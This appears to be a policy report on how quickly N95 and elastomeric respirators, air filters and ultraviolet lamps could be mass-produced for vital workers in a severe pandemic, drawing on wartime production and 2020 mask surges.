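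The plant opened on March 1, 1944, with fourteen tanks of 7,500 gallons each. Pfizer was soon making more penicillin in a month than it had in all of 1943, according to the American Chemical Society (2008). By then the War Production Board, the agency that directed US industry, had looked at more than 175 companies, chosen 21 to make penicillin, and given them first call on construction materials. US output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. (HistoryNet puts the 1945 figure at 7,052 billion.)

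Penicillin output rose more than 300-fold in two years, but it started from almost nothing, and much of the increase came from better molds and nutrients. A tenfold gain in yield adds as much output as nine extra factories, but managers can't schedule such a gain. The first large deep-tank plant opened more than two years after the New York meeting. Pfizer's experience suggests that it would have taken about one year if the process had been ready in December 1941.

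### Tanks, ships and shells

The United States government paid for many new war plants and had private companies run them, which spared the companies the risk of owning plants with no use in peacetime. The carmaker Chrysler signed such a contract for a tank factory in August 1940. Total American tank production rose from 331 in 1940 to 4,052 in 1941 and 29,497 in 1943. Design was the main obstacle. The early models were too light for modern tank warfare, and Cancian and colleagues write that standardizing production on the Sherman medium tank took several years.

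Other manufacturers ran short of materials. About six months after Pearl Harbor, the Higgins shipyard had to give up a months-old contract for cargo ships because it could not get enough steel. *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* (Biddle and Biddle, 2020) explains how such shortages arose. Steel mills needed some 32 million tons of scrap to match their 1941 output. Dealers' yards had plenty of scrap, but brokers were holding back 2 million tons to force up the government's maximum price, and many scrap workers had left for better-paid jobs in factories that themselves needed steel. Machine tools also failed to reach the firms that needed them. A company that had switched to war work might keep its old machines greased and wrapped in a storage lot while another firm on the same street searched for the same ones. Conditions improved only when the government took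 over allocation.

Production of munitions for Ukraine, including artillery shells, is a more recent and discouraging test. American plants were already making munitions when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, so they did not have to start from a new design. McGinn and Cassidy blame slow progress in munitions on problems with suppliers, contracting and the budget process, and conclude that money alone could speed up production only so much. Hacker's *Arsenal of Democracy* similarly describes modest gains over several years and many bottlenecks. The United States was not at war, so it had less reason to convert civilian factories or override other customers, but the case still shows that a frozen design and existing plants do not guarantee a fast increase in output.

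| Product | Decision | First delivery | Time to peak | Multiple of starting output | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British civilian gas masks | April 1936 | About January 1937 | 2 to 4 months after first delivery | From zero; about 3 times the early rate of 150,000 a week | Unsettled design, then missing sizes |
| US penicillin | December 1941 | March 1942 for one patient; March 1944 from the first large deep-tank plant | Still rising in 1945 | More than 300 times, 1943 to 1945 | Low yields, purification, scarce equipment |
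| US tanks | August 1940 (Chrysler contract) | Other plants already delivering | About 3 years | 89 times, 1940 to 1943 | Changing designs, retooling |
| US munitions for Ukraine, including shells | 2022 | Plants already delivering | Output still short of needs in 2025 | Modest gains, according to Hacker | Suppliers, contracting, budgets |

A large multiple was easier to reach for penicillin and tanks, which started from tiny amounts, than for munitions plants that were already in production, so the multiples don't rank the industries by effort. In an epidemic, how soon output rises matters more than the size of the increase.

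### Learning curves

Factories also speed up because the people in them get better at the work. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the labor needed for one unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If the share is s, then

labor for unit n = labor for the first unit × (1 − s)^(log2 n)

Suppose, for example, that the hours needed per unit fall by 20% each time the total number of units made doubles. If the first unit takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51.

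Liberty ships, standardized cargo vessels that American yards built in huge numbers, took 105 days from the laying of the keel to delivery in July 1942, just over 50 days in 1943 and 40 by the end of the war. If build time is used as a stand-in for labor, a 20% curve gives 84 days after one doubling of cumulative output, 67 after two, 54 after three and 43 after four. Reaching 50 days takes about 3.3 doublings, a tenfold increase in cumulative output, and going from 50 to 40 takes one more. A yard that had finished five ships in July 1942 would have reached 50 days at about its 50th ship and 40 days at about its 100th. Each further ten-day saving would have taken more ships, and the last would have taken about 50, as many as the yard had built up to then.

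Build time is an imperfect measure, because a yard can also shorten it by putting more workers or cranes on each ship. Some of the improvement attributed to learning in the example surely came from better equipment.

Learning depends on the number of units made, so it happens faster with simple products that can be made quickly. A shipyard might need a year or more to double its cumulative output four times. A mask factory making a steady 150,000 a week completes its first doubling by the end of week 2 and its fourth by week 16. The plan for Blackburn fits this pattern quite well. Going from 150,000 masks a week with 360 workers to 500,000 with 450 meant cutting the labor per mask by about 62%. A 20% learning curve would achieve that after 4.4 doublings, at around 3 million masks, and the country had three times that many by June 1937.

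Learning starts only with the first unit, so it can't shorten the lead time before production. It helps most with work done by hand. An experienced operator can load a molding press faster, but the rubber still needs the same time to cure. Once the press is the bottleneck, the factory needs another press to increase output further.

### Is World War II the right comparison?

In the spring of 2020, many Americans called for a mobilization against COVID-19 modeled on World War II's. Biddle and Biddle thought this task was easier in some ways, because the country needed a handful of medical products rather than thousands of weapon designs, and planners had computers instead of slide rules. But they warned that the wartime effort had been much slower than people remember. The government began active planning almost two years before Pearl Harbor, large quantities of weapons reached the field only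 in late 1942, and production peaked in late 1943.

French and British orders for combat aircraft had encouraged American manufacturers to expand from 1938. Army planners had surveyed factories across the country during the 1920s and 1930s, and over 90% of wartime ordnance contracts later went to companies they had surveyed, according to *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (Hacker, 2025). Winchester, a gun manufacturer, judged that its prewar dealings with the army had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle. The planners expected mobilization to take 18 months, but for many items it took two to three years.

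The wartime economy also had millions of unemployed people to hire and a homeland that enemies could hardly reach. An epidemic would make factory workers ill, and an attacker might also launch cyberattacks on the factories. Hacker points out that the United States could also postpone its largest campaigns until it had the weapons for them, whereas a government facing an epidemic can gain time only by slowing the spread.

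World War I is a better guide to what happens without warning, since the United States started mobilizing its industry only when it declared war. Artillery typically took 12 to 18 months to go from first order to quantity production, and the war ended 19 months after the declaration. A government corporation set up to build merchant ships had delivered 470 by the armistice in November 1918. It completed 2,312 in total, the last in 1922, so four fifths of the fleet arrived after the war. American troops could fight only because France and Britain supplied guns, tanks and aircraft, and a country in a pandemic could not count on such help.

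The best reason for optimism is that a mask is much simpler than a bomber or a howitzer. The Blackburn mask factory reached full output within a few months of opening, with a few hundred former weavers. Much of its nine-month lead time went into settling a design, whereas today's respirator makers already have approved designs and working production lines. The gas masks therefore deserve the most weight of the four cases.

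The British experience does not support a 30-day lead time for a new factory. The Blackburn plant opened 53 days after a settled design was announced, but suppliers had already built up stocks of parts, and work on the mill had probably begun before the announcement. If a country could match those 53 days without that head start, its factories would have 26 days of production before RAND's 79-day deadline, instead of the 49 that a 30-day lead time allows. The required peak would rise from 0.8 million respirators a day to about 2.8 million. With the 44-day deadline, the first respirator would come nine days too late. A 30-day lead time is plausible only where the building, tools and parts are already in place, which in practice means adding shifts and machines at factories that already make respirators.

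## Respirators

Mask makers tried this kind of expansion in 2020, with existing plants, proven designs and buyers for almost everything they made. The time each step took them is the best guide to how long the same step would take after an attack.

### Making an N95

Most of an N95's protection comes from one layer of fabric, which is also the hardest part to make. Manufacturers melt polypropylene, a common plastic, and push it through tiny nozzles. Air at about 250°C then hits the threads at roughly 300 meters a second and stretches them into extremely fine fibers, according to DW's *How mask filter fleece is made*. The fibers settle in a random tangle known as melt-blown fabric. Manufacturers give this fabric a lasting electric charge, which attracts particles that would otherwise drift through the gaps. Without the charge, the fabric would have to be much denser to catch as many particles,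 which would make it harder to breathe through.

An assembly machine lays the filter between outer layers, joins them by ultrasonic welding (rapid vibration that melts the plastic along a seam), and adds a nose strip and straps. N95 makers also run one layer through hot rollers to stiffen it so the mask keeps its shape, according to the OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID‑19 outbreak*. Automated lines usually make 35 to 200 masks a minute, and the fastest make about 1,000.

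Poor assembly can ruin a mask made from good fabric. Fastmarkets' *Know your face mask costs* describes a fabric maker that sent out rolls that had tested perfectly, only for the customer to complain that they weren't good enough. The fault was in the customer's assembly. If the welding is too hot, for example, the seams crack or melt into holes.

In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) must approve a respirator model before anyone can sell it as an N95. NIOSH also monitors the maker's quality plan, user instructions and packaging, according to the National Academies' *PPE/PPT Supply Chain and Standards During COVID-19* (2023), so a new factory needs approval for its procedures as well as its product.

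The melt-blown line is the machine with the longest lead time. Reifenhäuser Reicofil, a major German supplier, had been taking nine months to deliver one. In March 2020 it offered 3.5 months, according to Nonwovens Industry's *Reicofil shortens meltblown line supply to 3.5 months* (2020). The first customer expected to start production in August, more than four months after signing, making enough fabric for up to 1.8 million masks a day. Reicofil couldn't sustain that speed. It received 40 orders between February and July and delivered about one line a week, and by summer new customers faced a wait of 14 to 16 months, according to Nonwovens News' *Reicofil in a sold out situation*.

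Each N95 also takes up more of a fabric line's capacity than a surgical mask does. The Chinese oil company Sinopec built ten lines in early 2020, enough for 18 million ordinary masks or 3.6 million N95s, according to Argus Media's *PP still weak despite increased Chinese mask output*. If these are daily totals, as the close match with Reicofil's 1.8 million per line suggests, one line supports about 360,000 N95s a day. Giving each of RAND's 16 million vital workers a new N95 every day would then take about 44 lines, which Reicofil would need ten months to deliver at one line a week.

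Converting an existing line is sometimes quicker, but the owner may have to add charging equipment, new dies (the parts with the nozzles) and new dosing units. Fastmarkets' *Face masks* reports that buying a new machine was often simpler, despite the wait. The price of melt-blown fabric in Europe rose from about 10 euros a kilogram to 40 in the first quarter of 2020 and 100 in the second. Even at 100 euros, the fabric in one N95 would have cost about 40 cents, assuming about 4 grams per mask (a Reicofil line's daily output divided by 360,000 masks). Mask makers could have paid that, but by then there was hardly any fabric to buy.

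Assembly machines arrive sooner. Taiwanese companies cut the time to build a surgical mask machine from two months to one week, according to Taiwan Excellence, a body that promotes the island's industry. Respirators need different machines. The German firm Schott & Meissner developed one in less than four months, according to Siemens, which supplied technology for it. The machine makes up to 60 masks a minute, or 86,400 a day running nonstop, so making 16 million a day would take about 185 machines.

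### The ramps of 2020

China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic. It could produce about 20 million a day, but only 200,000 of these were N95s, a tenth of its estimated need in the outbreak, according to KrASIA's *How China tackled history's biggest mask shortage*. The outbreak came during the Lunar New Year holiday, when many factories were closed. On February 2, the country was making about 10 million masks a day, with 60% of its capacity back in operation, according to Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020).

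On February 29, 2020, China made 116 million masks, 12 times as many as on February 1, according to Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020). Some of that growth came from workers returning from their holiday. Compared with capacity before the outbreak, output rose about sixfold, which is still the fastest large expansion of 2020. In RAND's fast scenario, infections would grow nearly 300-fold in 28 days.

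Ren reports in *China boosts face mask production capacity by 450 per cent* that about 3,000 companies started making masks that month, including carmakers and the iPhone assembler Foxconn. The Chinese government also planned early for the fabric, and 103 companies helped increase the supply. The OECD thinks Chinese output may have reached 200 million masks a day by the end of March.

N95 output stayed far lower. By the end of February it was 1.66 million a day, or 1.4% of all masks, according to China Daily. The starting point is unclear. *Increased mask production, imports help ease supply shortage* (Zhao, 2020) reports that one official put N95 output at 600,000 a day on February 2, while another put it at 116,000 the following day. The lower figure is more plausible because it fits the capacity before the outbreak and a later report. Yicai Global's *China N95 mask, protective clothing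 production has surged, NDRC says* puts output on February 22 at 919,000 a day, nearly nine times the February 1 level. From the lower figure, N95 output rose about 14-fold in a month. Even so, China's mask industry, the world's largest, could have given a new N95 each day to only a tenth of the workers RAND classes as vital.

Taiwan concentrated on surgical masks, which fit loosely and are much easier to make than respirators. Estimates of its starting point range from 1.8 million masks a day (University of Alberta, 2020, *Taiwan’s COVID-19 Response & “Mask Diplomacy”*) to a capacity of 4 million a day (Wang, Chung and Mazzetta, 2020, *How a team of technicians is helping Taiwan triple mask production*). The government paid for new production lines, and about 100 technicians from companies across the island assembled 92 of them in six weeks. The original estimate was six months (Extrusion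 International, 2020).

Each line added about 100,000 masks a day. The second batch, of 32 lines, had a budget of about $3 million, or $93,000 a line (Taipei Times, 2020). The ministry in charge said Taiwan had enough raw material for 15 million masks a day until the end of June, so the number of working machines limited output at first. Output averaged 8.2 million masks a day in the first week of March (Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, *Starting March 5, everyone to be allowed for one additional face mask*, 2020). Two weeks later it reached 12.6 million on weekdays (Central News Agency, *Taiwan gearing up to produce 13 million masks per day*, 2020).

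The American company 3M is the closest model for a respirator surge, because it had prepared for one. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, it installed extra assembly lines in its respirator factories and left them idle. Bloomberg Businessweek's *3M doubled production of N95 face masks to fight coronavirus* reports that on January 21, 2020, headquarters told the plant in Aberdeen, South Dakota, to start its idle lines. The plant made most components itself, including the filters, so it did not have to compete for fabric. Its workforce grew from 650 to more than 700, and each new worker needed training and a medical exam. By the end of March, 3M had doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million N95s a month, 35 million of them made in the United States, according to 3M (2020).

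The American increase was smaller than the worldwide one. 3M later said that Aberdeen had made a billion respirators in 20 months, about four years' normal output. That implies Aberdeen alone normally made about 21 million a month, so the company's US output rose by at most two thirds in those first ten weeks. Further growth needed new lines and more floor space. The Star Tribune's *3M says it's on track with N95 production goals* reported that US output passed 50 million a month in July and that the company expected 95 million in the fall, a rate it did reach.

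| 2020 | China, all masks per day | China, N95s per day | Taiwan, surgical masks per day | 3M in the US, N95s per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outbreak | 20 million (capacity) | 0.2 million (capacity) | 1.8 to 4 million | At least 0.7 million |
| Start of February | 10 million | 0.1 to 0.6 million | First new lines under assembly | Idle lines restarted |
| End of February to early March | 116 million | 1.7 million | 8.2 million | Still rising |
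| End of March | Possibly 200 million | No figure | About 13 million | 1.2 million |
| Late April | No figure | No figure | 17 million | 1.2 million |
| July | No figure | No figure | No figure | More than 1.6 million |
| Fall | No figure | No figure | No figure | 3.1 million |
| Main limit | Closed factories, then melt-blown fabric | High-grade melt-blown fabric | Assembly machines | Staff and materials, then new lines and buildings |

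3M's standby production lines had a lead time close to zero, but there were too few of them. If the US plants had made 35 million N95s a month from the first day, they would have produced about 91 million by day 79, RAND's deadline, or fewer than six for each vital worker. The larger increase in production came in the fall, about six months after the deadline would have passed.

### Slow newcomers and bad masks

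Newcomers to N95 production took longer still, and approval was a common obstacle. Andrew Moy, who founded the Texas manufacturer Aegle during the pandemic, told a workshop that he needed three attempts and six months to win NIOSH approval (National Academies, *Standards and PPE Manufacturing Capacity*, 2023). By then he had missed much of the market. Another new company, Premium-PPE, made about 250 million masks but never tried to make an N95 because it did not expect to get approval at a reasonable cost or speed.

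The same system helped 3M. NIOSH had already vetted the company's quality plans, which made it easier to open new production sites, and the agency quickly extended approvals when 3M changed materials. This is another reason to place emergency orders with established respirator makers, though newcomers can still help by making surgical masks or parts.

Loosening the rules for everyone would be risky because many of the respirators on sale in 2020 were substandard or counterfeit. *Innovating Respirators* (Montazeri and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that 60% of the imported models sold under the Chinese KN95 standard in 2020 and 2021 did not meet the N95 standard. More than half of the children's masks that Aegle bought were fake. The US national stockpile also acquired some counterfeit or substandard products because its staff had to judge unfamiliar models while competing with buyers worldwide.

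Reicofil's sales director said that Chinese builders delivered more than 100 melt-blown lines between February and July 2020, but that many of the buyers could not make fabric good enough for an N95. He was describing competitors, so he had an interest in saying this. He also said that large numbers of new mask machines around the world had no fabric to run on. Nonwovens Industry later reported that Western investors announced many more melt-blown lines in the first half of 2020 than they installed. The number of machines ordered, or even delivered, can therefore greatly overstate what factories will produce.

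### Capacity in 2026

The American Medical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, said in July 2026 that its members can make about 435 million N95s a year and could raise this to as many as 1.5 billion in an emergency. It put routine US demand at about 450 million. These are the industry's own figures, from a press release that criticized New York's leaders for handing out Chinese masks (Textile World's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026)). The release gives no timeline for the increase.

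At full surge, the association's members could make 1.5 billion respirators a year, or about 4.1 million a day. That is a quarter of what 16 million workers would need at one each a day. The figure covers only the association's members. If 3M's peak output from late 2020 were added, the total would be about 7.2 million a day, still less than half of what those workers would need.

The total made by the deadline matters more than peak daily output. Suppose the members' output stays at its normal 1.2 million a day for 30 days, then climbs to 4.1 million over the next 60, the same lead time and ramp as in the earlier model. By day 79 they would have made about 150 million N95s. That is between nine and ten for each vital worker, but only if ordinary customers got none. Workers could make them last by wearing each one for about eight days, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that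 N95s often leak around the edges after long or repeated use.

Orders on this scale also take a long time to fill. The 2009 influenza pandemic was much milder than COVID-19, but a jump in N95 orders still created a backlog of two to three years, according to the National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019).

### Making an elastomeric respirator

Reusable respirators reduce the number of units that factories must make. The facepiece is plastic or latex-free rubber, according to *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19*. To make it, a machine injects soft plastic or liquid silicone into a steel mold, where the plastic cools or the silicone cures. Workers then trim the facepiece and fit the valves, straps and filter holders. The filters can use the same melt-blown fabric as an N95, but one set lasts many shifts, so a fabric shortage does less harm.

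The molds are likely to limit how quickly elastomeric respirators can be made. Toolmakers commonly take two to four months to cut and test a steel mold that shapes several parts at once. A mold that makes four facepieces every two minutes would produce 2,880 a day if it ran nonstop. Meeting RAND's 79-day deadline requires a peak of 0.8 million respirators a day, which would take about 280 such molds. A mold ordered on the first day might well arrive after the deadline. Simpler aluminum molds can be ready in weeks, but they wear out sooner and usually make fewer parts at a time. A government that wants elastomeric respirators quickly should have the molds made before an attack.

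Assembly is the next problem. Claudio Dente, whose company Dentec makes respirators, told the National Academies workshop that the company assembles its products by hand and had great difficulty hiring and training people during the pandemic. Emergency orders also disrupted deliveries to its regular industrial customers, some of whom would count as vital workers.

RAND doubts that the United States could make 16 million elastomeric respirators with filtered exhalation even in a year. But that would be about 44,000 a day, two to five times the rough estimate of normal elastomeric sales given earlier, which seems possible with a year's notice. Making them in 79 days would require peak production of 40 to 100 times normal sales, and no mask maker described here came close to such an increase in 2020.

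### Disposable, elastomeric or powered

Sixteen million workers using one N95 a day would need about 2.1 billion over RAND's 130-day timeline for a vaccine. With two days off a week, they would need about 1.5 billion, which equals a full year of the association's surge output. They would need only 16 million elastomeric respirators, plus replacement filters.

A third type, the powered air-purifying respirator, uses a battery and fan to push filtered air into a hood or mask. This flow keeps contaminated air from leaking in, and a loose hood works for people with beards. But the exhaled air usually leaves unfiltered, so the wearer can still infect others, and the fan makes conversation difficult. *De Novo Powered Air-Purifying Respirator Design and Fabrication for Pandemic Response* (Kothakonda, Atta and colleagues, 2021) lists prices of about $800 for cheaper models and $2,000 for mid-priced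 ones.

| | N95 | Elastomeric half-mask | Powered respirator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection factor assigned by US regulators | 10 | 10 | 25, or up to 1,000 if the maker demonstrates it |
| Filters exhaled air | Yes, on models without a valve | Only on some recent models | Usually not |
| Life in use | About a day | Up to thousands of shifts | Long, with new filters and batteries |
| Fit test | Needed | Needed | Not needed for loose hoods |
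| Normal price | About $1 | $20 to $40 | $800 to $2,000 |
| Units for 16 million workers over 130 days | 2.1 billion | 16 million | 16 million |
| Cost of those units | $2.1 billion | $0.3 to 0.6 billion | $13 to 32 billion |
| Hardest part to make quickly | Melt-blown fabric | Molds and assembly | Fans, batteries and controls |

The elastomeric total leaves out spare filters, cleaning and training. RAND also expects a rush order to cost more, so it allows $50 a unit, or $800 million in all. That is still well below the cost of the N95s at normal prices, and prices rise in an emergency. In March 2020, New York State was paying $7 each for masks that usually cost it 85 cents.

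US regulators assign the N95 and the elastomeric half-mask the same protection factor, but the elastomeric probably protects better in practice. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus et al., 2024) reports an expert's modeling in which a well-fitted N95 was good enough in most situations, but not when people shared a workspace for long periods. Elastomeric respirators did better because less air leaked around the edges, while the filters made little difference. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* cites a more pessimistic finding, that N95s would not keep indoor workers safe from a disease as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. The two findings are compatible, since people in control centers and food plants normally share rooms for long hours.

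According to Walker and colleagues, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific recommended stockpiles of 90% elastomeric and 10% powered respirators, because some workers cannot wear a tight mask. For 16 million workers, the powered respirators would cost at least $1.3 billion, more than twice as much as the elastomeric ones. Planners could save a lot of money by finding out how many workers need a powered respirator.

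### Fit, valves and comfort

A fit test checks the seal of an N95 or elastomeric respirator. In the basic version, the wearer reports whether they can taste or smell a test substance released nearby. According to Montazeri and Sandbrink, this takes at least 15 minutes, and longer if the first model doesn't fit. Testing 16 million workers would therefore take at least 4 million hours, or about 17,000 testers working eight hours a day for a month. Kothakonda and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of health workers fail, often because of facial hair or a small or narrow face. N95s also fit Asian women worse than many other wearers.

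Governments could relax fit-testing rules in an emergency, as US regulators have done in past pandemics. Some elastomeric models fit most people on the first try, so skipping the test would do less harm with those. Workers could also be tested before an emergency, but the result applies only to the model and size they tried, and they may be given a different respirator later.

Most older elastomeric respirators release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, which makes breathing easier but removes the source control that RAND's room calculation relies on. No major valveless model existed before 2020, but several do now. Manufacturers could also make filter adapters for valves already in use, which would be quicker than replacing whole respirators. RAND suggests a machine that would add rubber seals to existing N95s to make them reusable, but someone would have to develop it first.

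Comfort affects protection because people take off a mask that hurts. Montazeri and Sandbrink describe headaches and skin damage among health workers who wore respirators for long periods, and they cite studies in which workers found N95s more comfortable than elastomerics. Preferences seem to change when the danger is high. Walker and colleagues report that respondents to a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers preferred elastomerics in high-risk situations. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s. Their main complaint about elastomerics was that it was hard to make themselves understood. Some models have a speaking diaphragm, a thin membrane that carries the voice. This feature would be worth paying for in a workplace where a misheard instruction is dangerous.

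Reusable respirators also need cleaning. One procedure designed for crisis conditions took about 16 minutes per respirator, which would be a serious burden after every shift. Hospitals can clean many at once in their sterilization departments, but trucking companies don't have these. Giving each worker a personal respirator would at least avoid disinfecting it for the next wearer.

### Improvised designs

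When the normal supply ran out in 2020, engineers and volunteers designed their own respirators. Kothakonda and colleagues describe one of the better-documented projects, a powered respirator from a Boston group called PanFab. One version has a custom filter and a plastic housing that can be 3D-printed in small numbers or injection-molded in large ones. Another uses a vacuum-cleaner filter and a hard case made for a small pistol. Both rely on parts available outside the medical supply chain.

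The custom filter stopped 99.98% of particles at the minimum required airflow of 170 liters a minute; the standard requires 99.97%. The vacuum-cleaner filters passed one test, but in another they stopped only 99.18% and 99.58%. A filter that stops 99.18% lets through about 27 times as many particles as the standard allows. The blower delivered 240 liters a minute, and the low-airflow alarm was loud enough.

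These results come from university equipment because commercial test laboratories were unavailable or had long delays. Only one person tried the fit test, and only four gave their opinions of the prototypes. The target battery life was one hour, so a full shift could require several batteries. The group did not have NIOSH approval and said that anyone using the design would have to run their own tests. Printing the housing does not increase the supply of fans, batteries and fine filters. The design could equip a few dozen staff at a hospital, but it would not protect a national workforce.

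The clothing company Levi's designed a respirator that could potentially be made in larger volumes, because any garment factory could cut and sew it with standard machines. The design passed the performance tests required before an application for N95 approval. But NIOSH also assesses each factory, and the advantage of this design was that production could move between factories. Outside advisers told Levi's not to apply. The company has kept the design and a small stock of materials and says it could start production at a moment's notice, but it cannot sell the respirator as an N95 without approval.

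## Air filters, ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapors

To meet RAND's protection target, every vital workplace would need 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour, even if every vital worker wore an elastomeric respirator with filtered exhalation. Open windows and ventilation systems supply some of that. Filters, ultraviolet lamps and disinfectant vapors can supply the rest, but far more equipment already exists for some of these than for others.

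### Box fans and filters

High-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters catch at least 99.97% of the particles that are hardest to stop. MERV-13, a grade of pleated panel sold for heating and cooling systems, catches only about half of them in the worst case, according to *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration* (Kaufman, 2026). Higher airflow can make up for a less efficient filter in a room air cleaner, because the cleaner draws in the same air repeatedly. Moving 2,000 cubic meters an hour through a filter that catches half the particles cleans a room about as fast as moving 1,000 through a perfect one.

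The Corsi-Rosenthal box is a cube of four or five MERV-13 filter panels taped together, with an ordinary box fan on top. An untrained person can build one in well under an hour, and installing it only requires plugging it in.

Patel and colleagues use a makeshift unit of this kind to estimate how many the country would need. They assume each of the 16 million vital workers has 100 square meters of floor under a 3-meter ceiling, for a total of 4.8 billion cubic meters of air. Cleaning that air 2.5 times an hour takes 12 billion cubic meters of clean air per hour. One unit delivers about 1,200 cubic meters per hour, so the country would need 10 million units. The unit cost about $70 to build. They allow $100 each for a rush order, or $1 billion in total, and $50 each if the government buys over several years.

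The number of units needed is proportional to both the floor area, which is a guess, and the target rate of air changes. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends at least five air changes per hour in workplaces. Meeting that target with these units alone would take 20 million of them.

Some buildings could rely on their existing ventilation systems. If an office system moves the room's air through MERV-13 filters five times an hour, and the filters catch half the particles, it provides the equivalent of 2.5 changes of clean air an hour, which is RAND's figure. The building manager has to fit the right filters and keep the fan running when nobody needs heat or cooling, which Kaufman says people usually don't do. Ducts are common in the United States, Canada and Australia but rare in Europe and Asia, so this approach would help some countries much more than others.

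American homes contain about 100 million floor and window fans. If each lasts ten years, people replace about 10 million a year, or 27,000 a day. With the 30-day lead time and 60-day ramp used earlier, making 10 million new fans by RAND's 79-day deadline would require a peak of 0.5 million a day, about 18 times the replacement rate. Meeting the 44-day deadline would require a peak of about 6 million a day. People could also supply 10 million fans by bringing one home fan in ten to work, though not every fan has the square frame that makes a box easy to build.

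Filters are the tighter constraint, because few people keep spares. Ten million boxes with five panels each need 50 million panels. About three quarters of the roughly 130 million American households have central warm-air systems. If each of those households replaces its filter twice a year, the country uses about 195 million filters a year, or about 42 million in 79 days, which is close to the number needed. But many home filters are coarser than MERV-13, so manufacturers would have to switch production to the finer grade, and some of the finer media is the same melt-blown fabric that mask makers need. If each panel held 75 grams of it, 50 million panels would use as much as about 940 million N95s. A government short of fabric would do better to supply respirators first, since they contribute far more to RAND's target.

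Ready-made purifiers, whose sales rose sharply in 2020, are a more expensive substitute. Kaufman considers one that costs roughly $90 and cleans about 325 cubic meters of air an hour. Cleaning 12 billion cubic meters an hour would take 37 million of them and cost about $3.4 billion.

### Do filters prevent infections?

The largest real-world trial so far, led by the University of Bristol, found that portable HEPA filters made no difference to respiratory infections in older people's care homes, according to AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds* (2026). CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, from the University of Minnesota, reports that purifiers can prevent these infections, but only if people use them properly.

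Kaufman writes that commercial purifiers that clean a lot of air are too loud for easy conversation on the highest setting, so people unplug them. In the tests he cites, turning them down cut the clean air they produced by 40 to 50%. If workers turned down RAND's box-fan units and output fell by the same share, the country would need 17 to 20 million units instead of 10 million.

Even a filter that runs all day has a limited effect by itself. If a room's ventilation supplies one air change per hour and filters add 2.5, everyone's dose falls by a factor of 3.5. For a person who would have inhaled one infectious dose, the chance of infection drops from 63% to 25%. But someone who would have inhaled ten doses still inhales nearly three and has a 94% chance of infection. Filters also do little when an infected person coughs into someone's face, as can easily happen in a care home.

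The Bristol result therefore weakens the case for any plan that relies on air cleaners alone. It matters less for RAND's plan, in which respirators alone reduce the dose 40,000-fold. But no trial has tested respirators and air cleaning together against a disease as contagious as the one RAND plans for. Patel and colleagues propose testing the combination in military training barracks, where some sites would get both measures and others would get neither. If common colds and flu still spread at the protected sites, the plan would need reworking. Stopping them would be weaker evidence that the plan works, because ordinary viruses are much easier to stop than the disease RAND plans for.

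### Upper-room ultraviolet light

CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends germicidal ultraviolet light alongside filtration. Traditional fixtures use low-pressure mercury lamps, which emit at 254 nanometers. This wavelength irritates skin and eyes, so installers mount the fixtures high on the walls and aim them above people's heads. Air rises into the beam, where the light inactivates pathogens, and then sinks again. The method needs good vertical mixing, so it works best with ventilation or fans. Doctors tried it against measles in Philadelphia schools in the 1940s, according to Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses*.

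Mercury lamps are well suited to surge manufacturing. They turn 30 to 40% of their electricity into ultraviolet light, cost roughly $2 per watt of output and last about 10,000 hours. Factories already make them in volume because water treatment plants use them widely. Shortages would be more likely in fixtures that keep the beam away from people and in installers who know how to aim them, since a badly aimed fixture can burn workers.

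A newer design puts a fan in the fixture, so it does not rely on air drifting upward. In October 2026, a Canadian coalition announced plans to install an Ottawa-made version throughout hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) cites University of Leeds tests in which the device cut airborne pathogens by up to 99.7%. The pilots should show whether the device leads to fewer sick patients, but so far the hospitals have signed only letters of intent.

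Ultraviolet lamps can also go inside air ducts, where nobody can look at them. Kaufman argues against this because a duct that moves enough air for the lamps to help also moves enough for a MERV-13 filter to work instead. A lamp in a duct can also fail without anyone noticing.

### Far-UVC

Far-UVC lamps can shine directly on people, so they can clean the air between two people who are talking. The light comes from a tube of krypton and chlorine gas that emits mainly at 222 nanometers. Bacteria and viruses have no covering that blocks this light, but according to Scientific American, the skin's outermost dead cells and the eye's tear film stop it before it reaches living tissue.

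The lamps also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths. *Far-UVC*, by Miller, Eadie and colleagues, describes a 2015 study in which krypton-chloride lamps could redden skin, and examines the optical filters that manufacturers now add to block those wavelengths. Lamps made quickly in an emergency would still need these filters to be safe.

In a 2022 experiment, far-UVC cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes per hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*. The balance formula behind RAND's target implies that the total clearance rate rose about 62-fold, since 1.6% of the bacteria remained. With ventilation of three air changes per hour, the lamps would have added about 184, matching the reported figure.

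One affordable lamp in a real room does much less. Kaufman modeled the $500 Aerolamp in a 30-square-meter room with a 2.5-meter ceiling, keeping exposure within the recommended limits. A new lamp gave a median of 11.6 equivalent air changes per hour across 25 bacteria and viruses, with individual results from 0.44 to 44. That hundredfold range is a serious problem for planning a defense, because an attacker could choose an organism that ultraviolet light hardly affects.

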